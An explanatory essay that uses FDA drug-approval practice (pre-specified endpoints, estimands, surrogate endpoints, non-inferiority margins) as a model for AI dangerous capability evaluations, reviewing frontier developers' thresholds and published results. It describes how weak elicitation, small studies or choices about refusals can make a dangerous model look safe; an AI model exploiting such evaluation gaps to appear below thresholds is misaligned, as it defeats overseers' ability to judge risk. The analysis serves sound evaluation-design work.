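# Pre-specified endpoints and totality-of-evidence review: drug regulation as a model for AI dangerous capability evaluations

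## How drug approval joins a fixed test to a judgment

A primary endpoint is the one outcome that decides whether a clinical trial has succeeded. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, expects companies to name this outcome before the trial begins. Its reviewers then consider all the other evidence too, including other outcomes, side effects, earlier trials and laboratory work. Regulators call this a review of the totality of evidence. AI companies have to make a similar judgment before releasing a powerful model. They run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They then have to decide what mixed results mean overall, and they have often done so without saying beforehand which results would change their minds.

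### One drug from protocol to decision

The maker of a hypothetical heart failure pill (the "sponsor", in regulators' language) has run small trials to check safety and find a dose, and now wants to show that the pill works. The sponsor writes a protocol that sets out who may enroll, what they will receive and what the doctors will measure. The primary endpoint is death or a hospital stay for heart failure within twelve months. The protocol also lists secondary endpoints, which add information but don't decide the trial. Here they are death alone and the distance a patient can walk in six minutes. A statistical analysis plan sets out how the sponsor will handle the data, including problems such as patients dropping out.

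Pre-specification means settling all this before anyone has seen results. Registration means lodging the dated plan where others can later compare it with the published report. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance for companies, says sponsors should describe the primary analysis in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. It also says they should bring their whole approach to the agency no later than a meeting at the end of phase 2, before the large trials start.

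Regulators require sponsors to name the endpoint in advance because a drug that does nothing can look beneficial by chance. By the usual convention, the chance of this is 2.5% for any one outcome. If the sponsor could measure ten unrelated outcomes and pick its favorite afterwards, the chance that at least one would make the drug look beneficial would rise to about 22%. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity.

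In the trial, a computer randomly assigns 1,000 patients to the pill and 1,000 to a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who has which. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the pill, so a difference between them is hard to attribute to the natural course of the disease. Concealing the assignments makes it hard to attribute to hopeful observers. After a year, 200 patients on placebo have died or been hospitalized, compared with 160 on the pill. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that wide, in either direction, if the pill did nothing. Here it is about 0.02, below the customary cutoff of 0.05, so the trial has succeeded on its primary endpoint.

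The pill still needs approval. The sponsor files an application with the full data, and FDA physicians, statisticians and other specialists review it. Suppose they find that deaths alone hardly differ, with 60 on the pill and 62 on placebo, but that 30 patients on the pill had serious kidney injury, compared with 12 on placebo. Neither outcome was the primary endpoint, but both clearly matter. The FDA describes proof of effectiveness as "necessary but not sufficient" for approval. The agency must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

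Reviewers can also decide not to count a trial with a good p-value. One example in the FDA draft is a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in which the primary endpoint is the six-minute walk and many patients can tell from the drug's effects that they are taking it. Patients who know may walk harder, so the trial may provide little evidence about the drug even though its plan was sound and its p-value was good.

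### What the statute requires

Before 1962, American law required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. *Public Law 87-781* (U.S. Congress, 1962) added the second requirement, and its definition of "substantial evidence" now stands at 21 U.S.C. 355(d). The definition is one sentence with two parts. The first part specifies the kind of evidence required: "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by experts with the training and experience to evaluate the drug. The second part requires that those experts "could fairly and responsibly" conclude from this evidence that the drug will have the effect its label claims.

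Doctors' enthusiasm for a drug, however widespread, does not satisfy the first part, and neither does a persuasive account of how the drug ought to work, because neither is a controlled investigation. FDA regulations call for a suitable comparison group, a sound method of assigning patients to treatment, measures against bias, a reliable way of assessing how patients respond, and an adequate analysis.

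In the second part, Congress set no p-value or minimum size of benefit. The 0.05 cutoff is a convention, and the FDA may expect a stricter one where earlier evidence for the drug is weak, or consider a looser one where circumstances justify flexibility. Experts must be able to reach the conclusion fairly, but they don't have to be unanimous. The Supreme Court, however, in a 1973 opinion that FindLaw reproduces, read the 1962 law as directing the FDA to refuse approval where substantial evidence is lacking.

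The statute gives little support for setting rules such as the primary endpoint against expert discretion, as arguments about drug approval can easily do. Without a controlled trial, experts would have nothing reliable to judge, but they are still needed to notice problems such as the walking test going wrong or the kidneys failing.

### From two trials to one

The 1962 law uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA generally read as requiring at least two trials, each convincing on its own. A useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing one well-run trial at the usual cutoff, and a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. A second trial also offers some protection against mistakes specific to the first, which a p-value can't detect.

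In 1997 Congress added another route. The FDA may accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", if it determines, "based on relevant science", that the two are enough. The types that the agency set out in a 2023 draft, which the trade notice *FDA issues draft Guidance on Confirmatory Evidence of Clinical Trials* lists, include animal data, laboratory evidence of how the drug acts, results from similar drugs and records of how the disease runs untreated. (A confirmatory trial is something else. The FDA requires one after an early approval that rests on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood marker that stands in for the benefit patients care about.)

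FDA guidance from 1998 allowed a further exception: a single trial with very persuasive statistics, where a second would be difficult on practical or ethical grounds. Sasinowski (2014), in *Supporting Documents for Frank Sasinowski's May 20, 2014 Testimony*, included it with the two routes in the statute in a chart of accepted routes given to a House subcommittee. Single studies became normal, by one route or another. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one.

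In February 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics center, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one adequate and well-controlled study, combined with confirmatory evidence, would from then on be the FDA's "default position" for novel products. This partly described what the agency already did. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that Makary and Prasad had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence. As Kimberly Chew and Odette Hauke point out in Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, the agency changed its practice without any change in the law. Press reports such as The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) therefore slightly overstated the change by presenting it as the end of a requirement.

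The FDA then issued revised draft guidance in June 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interpreted it as shifting the focus from two trials to one, which used to be the exception. The draft is stricter in one respect, though. The FDA removed a passage from its 2019 draft about one trial being the legal and scientific equivalent of two, and stated that a sponsor with a single trial must always supply confirmatory evidence. A very persuasive trial needs less support than a moderately persuasive one, and early-phase data may be enough, but formally the trial can no longer suffice alone.

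The FDA still labels the guidance a draft, "Not for implementation", and the comment period closed in September. Makary resigned in May. In July, the regulatory affairs society RAPS reported in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* that the next acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had disowned some policies that the agency had announced through journal articles, although the two articles at issue did not concern the one-trial default. Diamantas has now left too, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported on December 1 that Sara Brenner would take over. A company planning a trial today can reasonably expect that one pivotal trial, meaning one that provides the main evidence for the application, may be enough, but it would be unwise to treat the matter as closed.

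Relying on fewer trials puts more strain on both the fixed test and the judgment. In Clinical Supply Leader, Chew and Hauke consider the risk that a failure of supply or conduct ruins a trial. If that risk is 4% for each trial and trials fail independently, a program with two trials has a 0.16% chance of ending up with no sound one, while a program with one trial has a 4% chance, twenty-five times as high. The judgment also gets harder because confirmatory evidence comes in many forms with no common scale. Someone has to decide how much weight to give an animal study relative to a trial in people.

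Europe has been more cautious about relying on a single trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the European Union, and the European Commission issues the license. According to Clinical Supply Leader, the EMA has accepted applications with a single study since 2001, provided the study is "exceptionally compelling" and its statistical evidence is considerably stronger than the usual 0.05 threshold. In September 2026 the EMA's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". Both agencies accept one good trial, but they differ over whether that should be the default or something the sponsor has to justify.

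### Dangerous capability evaluations

Suppose an AI developer has trained a new model and has published a safety policy with a capability threshold, the level of capability at which the developer says stricter safeguards or other action are needed. The threshold might be that the model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be too dangerous, so the developer's staff and outside testers gather indirect evidence. They give the model laboratory troubleshooting questions and compare its answers with those of human experts. They may also run an uplift study, an experiment in which some people attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and others attempt it without. For cyberattacks, they can have the model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets.

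All these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what the model can do. A model that fails with a careless prompt and ten minutes of computing may succeed with a better prompt and a full day. The results therefore reflect both the model's ability and the testers' effort, and it is not easy to separate the two afterwards.

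The developer then reaches one of three verdicts: the model is below the threshold, the model has crossed it, or the developer cannot rule out that it has. The verdict determines which safeguards the model gets and whether it goes on sale. The developer publishes the results and its reasoning in a model report, also called a system card. In the United States, no agency has to approve the model before it goes on sale.

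In a hypothetical evaluation, a model answers 70% of the laboratory questions correctly, where experts average 60%. In the uplift study, people with the model complete 1.3 times as many steps as people without it, but the study is small, and the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to nearly a doubling. Two biologists who spent a week with the model report that it made mistakes a novice would not catch. One company could cite the biologists to conclude that the model is below the threshold, and another could cite the question scores to conclude that it is not, without either misreporting anything. The evaluation lacks a rule-out criterion, a result stated in advance that would show the model to be below the threshold. The heart failure trial would have had the same problem if its sponsor had measured everything and named no primary endpoint.

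People compare the two fields because in both, the organization that stands to profit from a product runs or pays for much of the testing, the results rarely all point the same way, and somebody has to decide before the evidence is conclusive. Calls for an "FDA for AI" are usually about whether a government should have the legal power to license models. The comparison of how the two fields use evidence is narrower and does not depend on that question. Without any new agency, a developer could state in advance which result will be decisive and let outsiders weigh the rest.

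An AI capability evaluation could not simply copy a drug trial, however, because a drug company must prove that a benefit exists, while an AI developer is usually trying to show that a danger does not. If a drug trial is done carelessly, with too low a dose or too few patients, it tends to miss a real effect, and the sponsor does not get approval. A careless capability evaluation misses a real ability, which gives the developer the reassuring result it hoped for.

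## Choosing the main outcome and the threshold

The heart failure sponsor could have picked a different primary endpoint. Walking distance matters to patients and doctors can measure it within weeks, but it depends partly on how hard patients try. Death is unambiguous, but only 122 of the 2,000 patients died, and with so few deaths, a drug that prevented a fifth of deaths would probably show no clear effect. A blood marker of heart strain would be inexpensive and precise to measure, but improving it is not why patients take a drug. The sponsor compromised by choosing death or a hospital stay for heart failure. This outcome matters to patients, different hospitals can record it in the same way, and it happens often enough (to 360 patients here) for a trial of this size to produce a clear result.

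A drawback of this compromise is that the pill passed even though deaths barely changed, because nearly all of its benefit came from reducing hospital stays. Whether a hospital stay should count as much as a death is a question of values that can't be answered with statistics. The sponsor and the regulator have to settle it before the trial, when neither knows which answer would favor the drug.

### The five parts of an estimand

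"Death or a hospital stay within twelve months" still leaves room for dispute. If a patient stops taking the pill in the second month because it makes her dizzy, and goes into hospital in the ninth, it is unclear whether that should count against the pill. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines, addressed this kind of problem in an addendum, available in the United States as the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It mainly advises that, before designing the trial, sponsors should define an estimand, which is a precise description of the treatment effect the trial is meant to estimate.

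An estimand has five parts. The population is the group of patients the question is about. The treatment is what those patients receive and what the trial compares it with. The variable is what doctors record for each patient, and the summary measure turns those records into one comparison, such as a difference in percentages. The fifth part covers intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and either change what a measurement means or make it impossible. Stopping the pill is one example, and death is another if the variable is walking distance.

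The FDA describes several strategies for intercurrent events, and each one changes the question the trial answers. Under a treatment policy strategy, the dizzy patient's hospital stay counts like any other, so the trial estimates the effect of prescribing the pill, whether or not people keep taking it. A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened if she had not stopped. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so stopping the pill because of side effects counts as a failure. A while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before she stopped. A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to patients who could tolerate the pill, which is difficult because nobody knows which of the placebo patients those are. The agency is wary of some hypothetical strategies. Estimating how patients who quit over side effects would have done if they had continued may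 be of little use, since being unable to tolerate a drug can itself be a bad result.

A developer can write the same five parts for an AI evaluation. The example below is an uplift study built around a harmless laboratory task.

| Part | Heart failure trial | AI biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with heart failure who meet the entry criteria | Adults with a science degree but no experience of this kind of laboratory work |
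| Treatment | The pill plus usual care, compared with a placebo plus usual care | The model, in a version that does not refuse, plus the internet, compared with the internet and no AI model |
| Variable | Death or a hospital stay for heart failure within twelve months | Finishing the whole task within four weeks, as judged by graders who do not know who had the model |
| Intercurrent events | Patient stops the pill: count the result anyway | Participant gives up: count as not finishing. Someone in the comparison group uses a chatbot: estimate the result without it |
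| Summary measure | Difference in the percentage of patients with an event | Difference in the percentage of participants who finish |

Most of the entries in the last column could reasonably have been different, which might have changed the verdict. The comparison group is one example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, has a biology threshold based on what a model adds to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), mentions a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as a possible baseline for novel weapons. If a study instead lets the comparison group use last year's model, it measures what the new model adds to last year's, which could be close to nothing even if both models are dangerous.

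Refusals matter just as much in tests where the model works alone. Suppose a model gets 100 laboratory problems, refuses 30 and solves 42 of the other 70. If refusals count as failures, it scores 42%. If the testers estimate what it would have done without refusing, it scores about 60%, assuming the problems it refused were no harder than the rest. A developer that had set its rule-out criterion at 50% would reach opposite verdicts depending on a choice that many readers would never notice. The lower figure describes the product as sold, while the higher one describes what a determined user who got around the refusals could extract. For a capability threshold the higher one seems right, and OpenAI says it tests versions with a negligible rate of refusals, which avoids the guesswork. (A server crash that wipes out a transcript is another matter. The FDA would call that missing data, a problem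 for the analysis rather than for the question.)

The FDA also warns that when a trial aims to show that two treatments are about equally good, patients who drop their assigned treatment or take another one can make the groups look alike for reasons unrelated to the treatments. This warning is especially relevant to AI. In an uplift study, the measured uplift shrinks when participants stop consulting the model or when members of the comparison group secretly use a chatbot. A developer hoping to show little uplift has no commercial reason to prevent either.

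### CAST and the trouble with surrogates

Sponsors often can't wait for the outcome that patients care about, so they use a surrogate endpoint. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the usual cautionary example. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide, which the FDA had licensed for rhythm disturbances, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors reasoned that this would reduce deaths.

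The CAST investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to stay on it or switch to a placebo. Treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate before the comparison began. The organizers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. According to the full report, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

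The surrogate was plausible because extra beats did predict death. But a marker can predict an outcome without causing it, and a drug can affect the outcome in ways the marker doesn't measure. These drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms, and counting extra beats did not reveal that risk.

To validate a surrogate, researchers need evidence that when a treatment changes the marker, the outcome changes with it, ideally from many trials of drugs that work in different ways. A correlation among patients is not enough. Blood pressure is a fairly good surrogate for stroke by this standard, because several unrelated kinds of drug lower it and bigger reductions have generally gone with fewer strokes. For serious diseases, the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit.

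### Are benchmark scores surrogates for harm?

Benchmark scores have the same role in AI evaluations. Evaluators use a model's score on multiple-choice questions about laboratory work as a proxy for whether the model would help a person do that work, which is itself a proxy for whether someone makes a weapon and people die.

Some of these chains are long. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as protein stability. Testers grade each method's accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI calls the combination "a useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity, which it thinks could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. Even if that is true, many steps separate a novel way of predicting protein stability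 from a biological attack. Another evaluation Turner describes is closer to actual laboratory work. Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design a way of checking its findings. The simulation still leaves out contaminated samples and handling mistakes.

OpenAI labels EUREKA-Bench exploratory, and the contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations "used to assess" each biology threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". This resembles the distinction between primary and secondary endpoints, and it helps readers. However, readers can't tell from a heading in a finished report whether OpenAI drew the distinction before seeing the results, as it would have to for a primary endpoint to be credible.

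One way to validate a benchmark would be to copy what researchers did with blood pressure. They would run several models of different abilities, built by different developers, through both the benchmark and a hands-on uplift study. If models with higher scores consistently gave people more help in the lab, that would justify some trust in the benchmark, at least within the range of scores tested. This would be slow and expensive, and the next generation of models could fall outside that range before the study finished. No ethical study could count biological attacks the way the CAST investigators counted deaths, so researchers can only validate a benchmark against performance on a stand-in task. Beyond that, they have to rely on argument about who might attempt an attack and what is holding them back.

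The chain is shorter for cyberattacks, because testers can try a model on real software with the owner's permission. If the model finds an unknown flaw and writes working code to exploit it, the testers have observed the dangerous capability directly. Real-world damage would still depend on who used that capability and how well the targets were defended.

High and low scores should also be interpreted differently. Suppose that guiding a novice through the work requires the ability to answer certain troubleshooting questions. A model that fails those questions after a serious effort at elicitation probably can't guide the novice, while a model that passes may or may not be able to. Such a benchmark is therefore a reasonable surrogate for ruling out a danger but a poor one for establishing it, and once models start to pass, it isn't much use for either. The weak point is the assumption that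 a model must be able to answer the questions to be helpful. A model might help in some way they don't test, perhaps by planning the project or keeping a discouraged person going, and then even a low score would be misleading.

### How three companies word their thresholds

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, a model crosses the first biological and chemical threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not define how much help is significant, because it says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends requiring developers to make a strong argument for safety.

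OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI comes closer than Anthropic to a rule-out criterion because it sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests. These are scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal group of company leaders may conclude that a model scoring below them hasn't reached the capability threshold, and the group can look further if a model exceeds them. But the framework doesn't include the scores, and OpenAI says the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", wording close to the drug regulators' own. Regulators also have a fixed result that outsiders can compare with the judgment, which OpenAI doesn't provide,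 at least in its public framework.

OpenAI's decision about its model Astra is an example. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, citing evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. It gave no score below which it would have ruled this out. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The missing score did no obvious harm because OpenAI erred on the side of caution, but outsiders could not tell from the August announcement how much weaker a model would have had to be to get a different verdict. Between the two announcements, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework.

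Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its main thresholds. These are the minimal sets of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a path Google has identified. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Alert thresholds can combine test results with expert assessments and other information, and Google can adjust them, including after a model has reached one. The framework describes the purpose of alert thresholds but doesn't give a score for them, and it says Google's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

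These policies include some numbers, mostly about AI research. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities were advancing at double the earlier rate and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These criteria are more definite than "significantly help", but they describe the pace of a company's work, and someone still has to decide how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Anthropic, which revised its threshold in July, says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Neither company ties a biology or cyber threshold to a published test score.

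The vagueness goes well beyond these three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It predates Anthropic's and Google's 2026 versions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Unwillingness may also not be the whole explanation. A company that copied the best practice of all its peers would reach only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk, the lowest such figure of the study's four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may still be under development.

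### A published number: the Claude 4 acquisition trial

Anthropic published numerical thresholds in its May 2025 model report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants in the trial had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and others also had one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. Graders' scores averaged 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 1.70 times and 2.53 times. Using a simple model of expected harm, it had estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk.

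Both models' results were below 2.8. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it could not rule out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4 and released it with stricter safeguards, while Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary ones. This is acceptable in principle, and resembles an FDA reviewer holding back a drug that has passed its primary endpoint. But it means that readers can't tell from the 2.8 threshold what Anthropic would have needed to see to clear Opus 4.

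No result could have reached the upper threshold of five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25%, and no plan can score more than 100%, so the largest uplift the trial could have recorded was four times, however dangerous the model. Anthropic would have had to know roughly how the comparison group would score before it could pick a sensible multiple. Drug sponsors run small trials before large ones partly for this reason.

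Using a ratio as the summary measure adds to the problem, because when the denominator is small, a small change in it can change the ratio a lot. If the internet-only group had averaged 22%, the same 63% with Opus 4 would have been nearly 2.9 times as high, above the lower threshold. The gap in percentage points would have moved only from 38 to 41. All of these figures are also based on written plans, which are a surrogate for actually obtaining anything.

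### What result would have changed the verdict?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compared the conclusions OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had drawn about their models with the results they cited. Stein-Perlman found that the companies mostly did not explain why the results indicated safety, or what results would have changed their minds.

The biology evaluations were the clearest case. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and published four tests of its o3 model. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI noted that scores on the fourth were nearing the top of the scale. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that o3 was still below its threshold. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely get people past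 the key bottlenecks, but the numbers it gave were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly left unclear what they meant and which of the tests its verdict on Sonnet 4 depended on. Stein-Perlman called the threshold in the acquisition trial absurd.

Stein-Perlman granted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models were not dangerous, even though the company hadn't stated its threshold. The critique also covered elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. A company that hasn't said in advance how many attempts count could defend either figure.

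Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for companies to say what would change their minds, and a reporting standard called STREAM now includes much the same request. On the examples given, it is hard to dispute the first half of the critique, that the published reasoning did not support the verdicts. But "easy" seems too strong, because a company can't name the score at which a model becomes dangerous without some view of how scores turn into help for a would-be attacker. The acquisition trial is a fair illustration of how shaky such a view can be. Still, a company that reports a verdict must have had some such view, and it could at least write it down and say how uncertain it is.

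### The case against numerical lines

In October 2024, before that critique appeared, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained in its change log that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or may be too strict relative to the danger that matters. It added that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also dropped some fixed figures, including a sixfold safety buffer, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

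Tests go out of date quickly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench was saturated, meaning scores had risen too close to the top to be informative, and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling anything out. If the company had set a numerical threshold on LAB-Bench, every new model would by then have crossed it, and the company would have had to choose between applying strict safeguards to all of them and making an embarrassing exception.

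A deeper objection is that the benchmark may be a weak proxy. If it is only loosely connected to harm, any threshold set on it is arbitrary, and putting a number on that threshold can make it look more scientific than it is. The company may also start managing the score, which it can do without cheating, simply by not trying new prompts once the score is comfortably on the right side of the threshold. CAST shows the danger of trusting a good result on a measurement that hasn't been tied to the outcome.

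These objections are stronger against writing a test score into a policy that has to last for years than against choosing one for a single model. A drug sponsor picks an endpoint for each trial, using the best measurement available at the time. A developer could likewise choose its tests and rule-out criterion a few weeks before it evaluates each model. Anthropic's complaint about board approval is a reason to find a quicker way to approve the plan.

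A threshold can be useful without being exactly right. Nobody derived the 0.05 significance cutoff in drug trials from the needs of patients, but it still stops a sponsor from deciding afterwards that 0.09 was good enough. The weakness of proxies is a better argument for limiting what a threshold can decide than for having none. A developer could let a low score on a demanding prerequisite rule out the danger, provided outsiders agree that the developer made a serious effort to elicit the capability. A high score would only be a reason to run the more expensive hands-on study. When a test saturates, the developer would say so and name its replacement before testing the next model.

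## Setting the burden of proof and the error rates

After choosing a task and a threshold, a developer still has to decide what to assume about the model until the evidence shows otherwise. A drug trial starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the drug does nothing. A weak trial usually fails to overturn that assumption, so the sponsor has a good reason to run a strong one.

If a developer copies this test unchanged for an uplift study, the null hypothesis becomes "the model gives people no help". Suppose 20% of novices can finish a laboratory task with the internet alone, and access to the model raises this to 40%. A study with 80 people in each group has about a 79% chance of finding a difference at the usual 0.05 cutoff. With 20 people in each group, the chance is about 28%. The developer with the smaller study therefore has about a 72% chance of being able to report "no significant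 uplift", even though the model doubles people's success rate, and the smaller study also costs less. The burden of proof falls on whoever suspects that the model is dangerous, and those people usually didn't design or pay for the study.

### Starting from "dangerous"

The remedy is to swap the null and alternative hypotheses. The developer starts by assuming that the model is dangerous, meaning that its true effect is at least as large as some margin, and must produce data that would be unlikely if that were true. The developer must set the margin, which is the largest effect that still counts as acceptable, in advance.

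This test usually uses a confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The developer may clear the model only if the interval's upper end, called the upper confidence bound, is below the margin. Drug statisticians call this a non-inferiority test because sponsors mostly use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than the margin.

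Suppose the margin is 15 percentage points. In a study with 20 people per group, four finish without the model and five finish with it. The difference is 5 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −21 to +31, so the developer can't clear the model. In a study with 200 per group, 40 finish without the model and 50 with it. The difference is still 5 points, but the interval runs from about −3 to +13, so the model passes. Under the copied drug test, both studies would have found "no significant difference" and both developers would have gone ahead, whereas under the swapped test only the developer with the larger study can, because the smaller study can't rule out the danger.

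Halving the margin quadruples the required sample. If the model gives no help and 20% of people finish either way, the developer needs about 150 people per group for a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 15 points, about 340 with a margin of 10, and about 1,340 with a margin of 5. A developer will be tempted to choose a margin that fits the number of people it can afford to recruit. This is tolerable if the developer discloses it, because readers can then judge whether the margin is close to safe.

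An equivalence test also sets a limit on the other side. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), succeeds only if it rejects both the hypothesis that the effect is at or above the upper margin and the hypothesis that it is at or below the lower one. With a 5% error rate for each test, this amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval fits between the margins. A developer clearing a model needs only the upper test, because it doesn't have to rule out that the model makes would-be attackers less effective. An equivalence test is appropriate when a change in either direction would matter, for example when a developer wants to replace an expensive test with a cheaper one.

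*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied an equivalence test to AI models, though it measured safety problems such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than dangerous capabilities. Gringras registered a margin of ±2 percentage points in advance, then tested whether safety scores changed when software called a scaffold fed the questions to the model and managed its work. In over 60,000 scored evaluations, two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 points, a difference that was statistically significant but within the margin. A significance test alone can mislead, because almost any difference becomes significant with enough data, and a large difference can be missed with too little.

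### The diabetes-drug margins

The closest precedent in drug regulation is a rule about diabetes drugs. For years, companies won approval by showing that their drugs lowered blood sugar, a surrogate that predicts some complications, such as eye disease. But heart disease is the leading cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes, and the approval trials gave little information about it. In a background document, the FDA (2018) describes how concern about heart risk grew. In five pooled trials of a drug called muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups. The rate was 2.23 times as high, but with so few events, the confidence interval was wide, from 1.07 to 4.66. Then in 2007, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, already on the market, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%.

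FDA's 2008 guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* put the burden of proof on the sponsor by asking it to show that a new drug did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. The agency measured this risk as a ratio, the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes on the drug divided by the rate in the control group. Before applying for approval, a sponsor had to show that the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug was otherwise worth approving, the sponsor generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the sponsor generally didn't need another trial.

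Both numbers were judgment calls. Most members of the expert panel the FDA consulted that summer thought a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable. If 20 in every 1,000 patients would have had a heart attack or stroke in a year anyway, a ratio of 1.3 means six more per 1,000, or 6,000 a year among a million users. The FDA set the looser margin of 1.8 because it didn't want to hold every drug back until a very large trial had finished.

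The size of such a trial depends mainly on how many events it must record. To have a 90% chance of passing if the drug is harmless, a trial with two equal groups needs about 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)² events, where M is the margin and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 122 events for a margin of 1.8 and about 610 for 1.3. Actual plans were close to these figures. The organizers of SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide designed for the 1.8 margin, planned to continue until they had at least 122 events. *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, by Hirshberg and Katz, cites 600 to 700 events for the 1.3 margin.

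To avoid uninformative passes, the FDA also told sponsors to include older and sicker patients, who have more heart attacks, and to have an independent committee classify the events without knowing who had taken the drug. The agency warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even if the upper end of its confidence interval was below the 1.8 margin. The lower end would then be about 1.25, so the trial would have met the margin while showing that the drug was harmful.

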